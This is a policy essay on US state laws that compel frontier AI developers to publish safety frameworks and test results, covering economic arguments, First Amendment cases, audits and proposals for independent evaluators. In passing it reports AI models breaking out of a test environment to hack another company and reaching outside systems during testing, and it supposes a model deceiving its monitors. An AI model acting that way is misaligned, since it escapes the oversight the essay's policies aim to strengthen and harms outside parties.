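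The agreement among these people is less impressive than their range of institutions suggests, because several of them worked on the same reports. Singer was a lead writer of both the California and the Carnegie reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, helped lead the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, on which Ball advised. Bailey's support is better evidence that the idea appeals beyond this circle.

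### Why the public and not only the government

In most cases, Bommasani and colleagues prefer that developers publish this information rather than give it to a government in confidence, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and because public agencies have limited staff. Confidential reporting makes more sense for details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

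Federal policy in 2026 gave supporters of compulsory publication an example of the alternative, government review in secret. In June President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the White House decided to keep the process secret. She accepts that reviewing powerful models is reasonable but objects that outsiders cannot tell which models qualify or what the reviewers look for. She notes that export controls on encryption long combined published thresholds with classified assessment methods.

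Publication also makes it easier to hold a company to its claims. Many whistleblower laws protect only employees who report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it would be unprotected. Anthropic's proposed ban on lying was meant to close this gap. Under the ban, an engineer who knows that her company falsely certified running a test could report an offence, and existing protections would apply to her.

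US consumer-protection law already forbids deceptive commercial claims, so a company that lies in a voluntary system card takes some legal risk. It can avoid that risk by publishing less. A disclosure law removes this option, because failing to publish also becomes a violation.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Bommasani and colleagues use two older industries to show what can happen when companies know more about a danger than the public does. By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the federal government required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to one line, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each packet. Lawsuits eventually made the internal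 evidence public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and projected that its concentration would grow 25% by 2000. Researchers at ExxonMobil later forecast global warming with considerable accuracy, but the company publicly described such forecasts as speculative. An engineer warned the trade body's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the trade body published a booklet that played down the risk.

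The paper explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have asked for transparency and published safety frameworks. But the same incentive applies, because a company that profits from a product and holds the best evidence of its dangers has a reason to keep that evidence private.

These histories only partly support a duty to publish. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official, formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so by then the public's main problem was that tobacco companies were spending money to make the available data look doubtful, rather than a lack of data. A ban on misleading statements, like the one in SB 53, addresses that conduct more directly than a duty to publish a framework. Bommasani and colleagues draw the related lesson that transparency is not enough unless independent bodies can verify what companies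 say.

Another difference is that tobacco and oil companies had firm internal findings to hide. Methods for testing AI models are immature, so a developer may not know how dangerous its model is and may have no such findings to disclose.

The same report cites pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of successful regulation. Federal regulators estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and requiring them did not make cars unaffordable or less useful. But carmakers had to install the belts, builders have to follow the code, and regulators evaluate whether pesticides are safe, so none of these examples shows what happens when a law requires only publication. They support the view that an industry can be profitable under safety rules, which is also an argument for going further than SB 53.

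### Why voluntary publication might be enough

Economists have a good argument, usually called the unravelling argument, that companies will reveal what they know without any law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. If sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it, buyers who don't know the quality will become suspicious of any seller that offers no proof.

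Suppose five developers have models with true safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible, because a better reputation brings customers. A developer can publish its true score at no cost but cannot fake a higher one.

If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume that every developer has the average score of 60. The developers with 80 and 100 score higher than that, so they publish. Outsiders now know that the silent developers have scores of 20, 40 and 60, and they lower their estimate to 40. This gives the developer with 60 a reason to publish, and the process continues.

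| Scores of the silent developers | What outsiders assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

In the end, only the worst developer stays silent, and outsiders know its score anyway because they take silence as a sign of being the worst. If AI development worked like this, a disclosure law would add nothing.

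### Where the argument fails for AI

To publish credible evidence about an AI model, a developer needs staff to run and write up the tests. It may also have to give outside evaluators access, and it may reveal something useful to competitors. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and outsiders assume that each developer that stays silent has the average score of the silent group. Suppose also that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 25 points of reputation. The developer with 100 still publishes, since it ends up with the equivalent of 75 instead of 60. Outsiders then assume 50 for the rest, so the developer with 80 publishes to get 55. The assumption falls to 40. The developer with 60 would now get only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. Outsiders therefore treat the worst developer as twice as safe as it is.

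Outsiders also can't tell whether a silent developer tested its model for help with biological weapons and disliked the result, or never ran the test. Suppose publication is free again and the example includes five more developers, with the same spread of true scores but no test results. These five have nothing to publish, and their true scores average 60. If the tested developers with scores of 20 and 40 also stay silent, the average for all seven is about 51. That is higher than either developer's own score, so both are better off staying silent, and unravelling stops.

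The most serious difficulty is that customers do not bear most of the harm. A business choosing a model for its call centre cares about price and quality, but has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. The pathogen's potential victims have no part in the purchase. If safety matters to customers only a tenth as much as the original example assumed, even the best developer gains the equivalent of 4 points by proving its score, and none of the five will do so if it costs more than that. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with tobacco and cars, because people can refuse to smoke or can wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of the effects of widely used AI on society.

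Before the state laws, market pressure had not produced anything close to full disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they had made public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the developers were doing to reduce them. The index doesn't measure how safe the models are, so the scores aren't evidence that the companies that disclosed less had more dangerous models.

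Compulsory publication addresses two of these failures well. Companies cannot choose to stay silent when proof is expensive, and the requirement does not depend on customers caring about strangers. But it cannot by itself reveal a test that a company never ran.

### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A duty to publish could lead companies to run fewer tests. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, makes this argument. A company has little to fear from testing if it can withhold bad results, but it may avoid testing if it must publish whatever it finds.

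For example, suppose outsiders assume a score of 60 for any developer that publishes no result. A test costs the equivalent of 5 points and is equally likely to show a score of 90 or 30. If publication is voluntary, the developer publishes a 90 but hides a 30, and outsiders still assume 60. Its average score is then 75, or 70 after the cost of the test, which is better than the 60 it gets without testing. If publication is compulsory, the average is 60, or 55 after the cost, so the developer does better by not testing.

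Polinsky and Shavell describe a tradeoff that lawmakers have to weigh. Consumers benefit if a company must share the information it has, but companies may skip tests if they would have to disclose the results. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if companies are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for the harm their products cause even when they took care, because the risk then costs a company the same whether or not customers know about it. After the dispute over SB 1047, however, several state bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

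AI developers have their own reasons to test, since they need to know whether a model works and a disaster would hurt them too. The objection that compulsory publication discourages testing therefore applies mainly to tests that are expensive, likely to bring bad news and of little commercial use. Many tests for catastrophic risk fit that description. The natural reply is that a law requiring companies to publish their results must also require them to run the tests.

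SB 53 does this only in part. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists writing, publishing and implementing the framework as duties, so a developer that ran no tests would struggle to comply. But because each developer writes its own framework, it can leave out tests that it fears would produce bad results.

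The same freedom applies to tests that a developer runs out of curiosity. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, so an extra experiment may never appear in it. This preserves some of the incentive to explore that Polinsky and Shavell worried mandatory disclosure would weaken, but it also lets a company keep an alarming result to itself. The ban on misleading statements limits that secrecy, since the developer could not then lawfully call the model safe.

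California has not yet required anyone to check the choice of tests. The two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate who may conduct an audit but do not require developers to have one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. If the legislature adopted his November recommendations, the state would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would largely answer Polinsky and Shavell's objection. The public seems likely to approve. In a Carnegie Endowment survey reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

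## The case against compulsory publication

Some opponents of disclosure laws reject any legal duty to publish. Others would accept a single duty set by Congress and object only when states set their own. Objections to having fifty different sets of rules do not apply to a single federal set.

The Trump administration has mostly objected to state laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", as CSIS notes, and in December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. But the order also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. OpenAI objected that SB 53 would duplicate other requirements. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice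 or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which he said could squeeze out start-ups. The firm has large investments in AI. The most sweeping objection comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which argues in court that a California disclosure law violates its freedom of speech. If judges accepted the broadest version of that argument, Congress could not easily require disclosure either.

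### Whether the risks are too speculative

Opponents say that legislators should respond to harms that have occurred or can be measured. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to win regulation that suited it. Whatever Anthropic's motives, its risk ratings are hard to interpret. Its rating of misalignment risk went from "very low but not negligible" to "low" during 2026, but without an agreed scale, readers cannot tell how far the probability moved. A law that compels companies to publish such judgements may make guesses look official. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, similarly argues that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and against which standard.

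The best reply comes from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that is usually hostile to regulation. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* starts from the same lack of agreed standards and concludes that SB 53 is tolerable. The law does not impose technical requirements or make companies seek approval before release, so California commits itself to little if the feared dangers turn out to be exaggerated. Meanwhile, the reports may give legislators the information they need to write better rules. Reason prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, which it calls heavy-handed.

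Events in 2026 also weakened the objection as it applies to cyberattacks. After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House explored reviewing powerful models before release, according to CSIS, although its June order made participation voluntary. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. These events provide much less evidence about biological weapons, or about a loss of control that kills dozens of people.

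Opponents can also argue that existing law reaches reckless developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested the allegations yet. But the state sued four months after the attack, whereas supporters of disclosure want outsiders to know about weak safeguards before an attack happens.

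### Fifty states and one industry

A developer usually sells the same model nationwide, so one state's unusual rule can impose costs everywhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example Schruers gave on 1 December of online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

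CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put no duties on ordinary businesses that adopt AI, so they can account for very little of the total.

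The three frontier laws also differ less than once seemed likely. When Reason warned of a patchwork, New York's bill still selected models partly by training cost, with thresholds of about $100 million and $5 million. New York has since adopted most of California's wording. A company can now write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours, which also satisfies California's 15-day limit. It must still register in two states and pay for an audit in Illinois, but nothing in the three laws obviously forces it to break one to obey another.

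Opponents have a stronger case about future requirements, which could together become a burden even if each is reasonable. New York's regulator can add requirements without a new statute, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce his bill on safety protocols and incident reports.

### The federal attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025, Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws through a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

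Federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress override state law, but an executive order, which is the president's instruction to his own departments, does not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has made this point at every stage. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

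xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law, which was broader than the frontier disclosure laws. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had decided the cases, so the pressure may have worked without a ruling. The Justice Department has since folded its task force into a new one. The new task force's duties listed in MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* concern crime, civil enforcement and coordination, and do not include suing states.

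The argument in Congress has moved towards a federal duty to disclose. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 1 December Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a three-year pre-emption provision in what Keith calls the proposed Frontier AI Act.

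Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline on 19 November that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum. It would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. If Congress set a ten-day limit for reporting incidents, for example, that limit would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours, so a national company would still face two deadlines. Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him once Democrats control Congress in January. Butler and Fiefia both doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year.

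People on both sides agree that catastrophic risk is a national matter. Fiefia would leave dangers that cross state lines to the federal government, and PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the country's governors took a similar bipartisan position on 22 November. The two sides disagree about what states should do until Congress acts. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the conference covered by Broadband Breakfast in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, and that the federal government cannot reasonably do nothing while telling states to do nothing too. The patchwork objection is a much stronger argument for a federal disclosure law than for having no law.

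### What publication gives away

A detailed safety document is useful to attackers as well as the public. If a developer publishes the exact wording that got past its biological-weapons filter, it shows others how to defeat the filter. If it explains how it guards the weights of an unreleased model, it shows thieves which defences they must get past. Competitors may also learn which training methods worked, or how much computing power they took. xAI makes this commercial argument in its lawsuit, claiming that forced disclosure of its trade secrets amounts to destroying its property, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

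The danger depends on what a developer discloses. The public learns a good deal from the statement that a filter stopped 94% of simulated attacks, but an attacker learns very little, because anyone with access to a released model can try attacks on it anyway. Descriptions of computer security are more sensitive, since outsiders cannot easily probe a company's internal network. The names of the executives who approve a release are hardly sensitive.

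Defenders of the laws reply that companies may redact, and that SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, not the full assessments. This answers most of the security objection, but redaction makes the documents less useful as evidence. Suppose a company describes ten tests in a system card, reports that the model passed six, and redacts the other four, citing public safety. Readers cannot tell whether the redacted text contains dangerous biology or embarrassing failures. An official who sees the full text could tell, so the security objection is partly a reason to give regulators more information than the public gets, as the EU does.

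### Whether reporting costs favour the largest companies

A company must pay lawyers, evaluators and writers roughly the same amount to prepare these documents whether it has one million customers or a hundred million. Opponents conclude that compulsory reporting protects big companies from smaller competitors. Sacks made this charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "regulatory capture", or bending public rules to its own advantage.

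Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers, even among the companies that SB 53 covers in full. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on it, 40 times the 0.025% spent by a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

However, the publication rules mostly don't apply to start-ups. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and even then it owes little more than a page about each release. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training at that scale takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million. Newer chips will lower the cost, but a company that can spend close to that much on one model can afford to write a page about it.

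Reason's own worry about the threshold suggests that the law would not favor incumbents. It says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model after four years with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover that developer. A fixed threshold would then exempt efficient newcomers while still covering companies that train inefficiently.

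A disclosure law also favours a company that already publishes, such as Anthropic, over a more secretive competitor of the same size that must build a new department to comply. Reason objects to the quarterly internal-use summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed. It warns that the summaries will become "bureaucratic sludge" unless state officials analyse them. It adds that such a failure might push legislators towards heavier regulation, which opponents most want to avoid.

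### When the state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts give the government more leeway when the speech is commercial. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, distinguishes two questions that decide many cases: whether a compelled disclosure is commercial speech and, if so, which of two standards applies.

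The easier standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to include that information. Under this standard, a state may compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Other commercial disclosures usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without reaching much further than necessary. Non-commercial speech gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving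 it.

Three later cases narrowed the room for disclosure laws:

- In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. *Zauderer* did not apply, the Court said, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is hardly an uncontroversial subject.
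- In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014, reaffirmed in 2015), a federal appeals court in Washington considered a rule about minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies had to say publicly if they had not found their products to be "conflict free". The court struck down that statement because it made a company brand its own goods as morally tainted, but left in place the duty to trace the minerals and report on them.
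- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked part of a law on social media. Companies had to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this compelled them to express opinions on contested subjects, and applied strict scrutiny.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on climate reporting in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, is now the closest guide to how SB 53 might fare. The court allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, reasoning that this information is factual and bears on investors' decisions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of such disclosures to "product warnings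 in capital markets". But the court found that California probably cannot make companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Those reports call for predictions about future laws and lawsuits and for judgements about how climate change should affect a company's strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges would have blocked the emissions reports too. He argued that a disclosure does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes.

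### Test results and views about catastrophe

Suppose a law requires a developer to report that its model, with safeguards off, correctly answered 61 of 100 questions about handling viruses, and that an outside group ran the test. Unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, this statement reports a past fact about the developer's own product. It contains no moral label like the one in the minerals case and no position on a public controversy. A court that followed *Sanchez* would probably treat it like the emissions figures and apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard.

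California would still have to connect the result to a commercial transaction, although the people most at risk from a pathogen are not the developer's customers. The state could answer that investors and business customers care about a developer's exposure to lawsuits and bans. It would also need evidence that disclosure does some good. In *Sanchez*, the court credited studies showing that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under compulsory reporting. It rejected the state's separate claim that the law would prevent misleading speech, because the record did not support it. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no comparable studies support it.

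A duty to describe one's view of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to legal challenge. "We consider it unlikely that this model will escape our control" is a prediction on a subject that divides experts and politicians, and the developer must address catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. This requirement looks much more like the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit rejected, and a challenger could also cite *X Corp.* to argue against making companies explain where they draw contested lines.

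The state can reasonably answer that much of a safety framework consists of facts about the company's own operations, such as which tests it runs, who reviews them and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The company also sets its own thresholds and is free to say that it thinks the danger is remote. A cautious legislature could require only the facts and make forecasts optional, but readers would then lose the company's explanation of why it thinks its test results are good enough.

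### Lawsuits so far

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no lawsuit directly challenging SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The most relevant case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a separate California law that requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. Transformer reports that rulings on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do little damage to other disclosure laws. SB 53 is also better protected against a trade-secret claim because it expressly allows companies to redact trade secrets.

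According to Lawfare, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AB 2013, but he examined it more closely than courts have traditionally examined such laws and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win on free speech grounds. xAI has appealed and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient test associated with *Zauderer*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could also do harm, because laws would pause and restart unpredictably while models kept improving.

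At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure of drug prices and climate data. A summary of training data, like a test result, is a factual account of a company's own product. If California wins on that basis, the duty to publish test results would be strengthened, but the duty to assess catastrophic risk would still be open to the objection that succeeded against the climate-risk reports.

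## The case that publication is not enough

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had campaigned for disclosure laws, said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is progressing so rapidly. The company now wants outside evaluators to examine developers' claims and the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. He saw disclosure as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. He thinks it is now time for those rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He is less definite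 about other dangers, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". His evidence therefore supports strict rules on hacking more directly than on pathogens or loss of control, although Anthropic wants the same regime for all three.

### How Anthropic's request grew in a year

The detailed proposal, which Anthropic (2026) called its Advanced AI Framework, is mainly for the US federal government.

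| Subject | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest; suggested thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Those training models with more than 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms; misaligned models acting autonomously | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research |
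| Safety framework | Publish it and certify compliance | Also name the executive responsible, and certify compliance to a government agency every year |
| System card | At each deployment, with updates after substantial revisions | At general release, if the model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards |
| Report on overall risk | None | At least every six months, including much riskier models used internally |
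| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | None | Regular, with a published review |
| False statements | Illegal | Illegal, with wider coverage |
| Power over release | None | Government can block or deter deployment |

Most of the changes make the proposal stricter, but some make it narrower. The rules would probably cover fewer developers, because the revenue threshold is five times the figure suggested in 2025 and counts only revenue from AI. Capital spending also no longer makes a company subject to the rules, and to be covered, a company must also train models above the computing threshold. The new list of priority risks omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could also release a cheaper, less capable model without a system card if its safeguards were as good as before, whereas California requires a transparency report for every new frontier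 model.

Anthropic's rule for the six-monthly risk reports is more demanding than anything in SB 53, California's law. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. If redacting four failed tests made a moderate risk look low, the report would break this rule even if each redaction protected a real secret. The theft of model weights would also count as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt, which would close a gap in SB 53.

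### Why a truthful document may not prevent harm

A developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. Suppose a company promises to give each new model 50 multiple-choice questions about viruses and to add safeguards if it scores above 95%. A model scores 90%, and the company releases it without safeguards and publishes the score. The company has kept its promise and told the truth, even if most specialists think that a model scoring 70% could help someone make a pathogen. They can criticise the plan, but California has no clear ground for penalising the company. Some critics thought the state's law, SB 53, was too weak from the beginning. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that provisions on safety and liability were traded away after lobbying by the technology industry.

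Readers also cannot check tests they did not run. Suppose a system card reports that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. If the model has a 12% chance of success at every task and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries each task ten times will complete about 72% of them (1 − 0.88^10). The 12% figure is accurate, but a reader who sees only that figure could greatly underestimate the danger. SB 53 does not require developers to report the second figure, and an outsider cannot calculate it without knowing how the company ran the test and whether repeated attempts help.

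The last part of the argument is that publication can come too late. A developer can publish its transparency report when it releases a model to customers, so the model may be in use before anyone outside the company has read the report. Some harm occurs even before release. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that models from OpenAI and other developers have accessed external systems during testing. A report due at release comes too late to warn the owners of those systems.

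Supporters of disclosure can reply that developers release models often, so criticism of one system card can improve the tests for the next model, and that developers publish safety frameworks in advance, which gives specialists time to challenge a bad threshold. Public criticism works for problems that grow gradually over several releases, but it offers little protection against a disaster caused by the first model capable of one.

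### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Large developers must comply from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the state's House 110–0 and its Senate 52–5. However, the law firm FMG Law described the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups.

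The developer hires a private auditor, which must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

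The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. National Law Review says the state receives the full report, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly entitles state officials only to the redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, so it can remove part of an auditor's criticism if it can justify doing so on grounds such as trade secrecy or security.

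Unlike a reader of a system card, an Illinois auditor can compare a published score with the original test results and judge whether each redaction was necessary. But her task is to check whether the developer obeyed the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. She would find that the company with the 95% threshold had complied. Another section covers reporting incidents to the state, so she need not check whether the company reported them on time unless it committed to that in its framework.

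In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley takes a broader view and expects AI audits to involve judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. A good auditor may well comment on both, but the Illinois statute doesn't require her to give her own opinion on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case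 to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a more selective status, "independent verification organisation". The agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

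The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, states that no developer has to engage one of these organisations to operate in California. It also gives them no right of access, so they see only what a client agrees to show them. An earlier version would have created a state commission to oversee AI development, but the final law does not. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

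A developer still has a reason to use the scheme, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by a model may consider an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813, although the audit doesn't decide the case. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California's example next year. California's rules on auditors would matter more in a state that, like Illinois, requires developers to commission audits. But Illinois's audits begin a year before California must open its register.

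### Evaluators who judge the risk itself

Anthropic's June proposal would require each developer to engage a qualified evaluator, within six months of the law's enactment, to assess independently how dangerous its models are. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator could object to the 95% threshold itself, while an Illinois auditor only has to check that the company applied it.

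The evaluator could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish what it wanted, including complaints about how the company treated it. METR had less freedom with Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final wording.

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. This was the first of three proposed steps, followed by industry coordination on the pace of progress and then global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

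An embedded evaluator could watch a model while the company is training it or using it internally, months before a transparency report is due. If staff discovered that a model had been deceiving their monitoring system, the evaluator might learn of it the same day. Under SB 53, the public might see only an anonymised entry in a state summary the following year.

How much evaluators learn will depend on their terms of access. They would need to read records of what the models did, speak to staff privately and publish without the company's permission. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, perhaps just when the evaluator has found something serious. Even an evaluator with excellent access cannot stop a release unless someone gives it that power.

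### Government power to stop a model

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. Under his plan, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would test models for the four priority risks. The government could then block or reverse a release.

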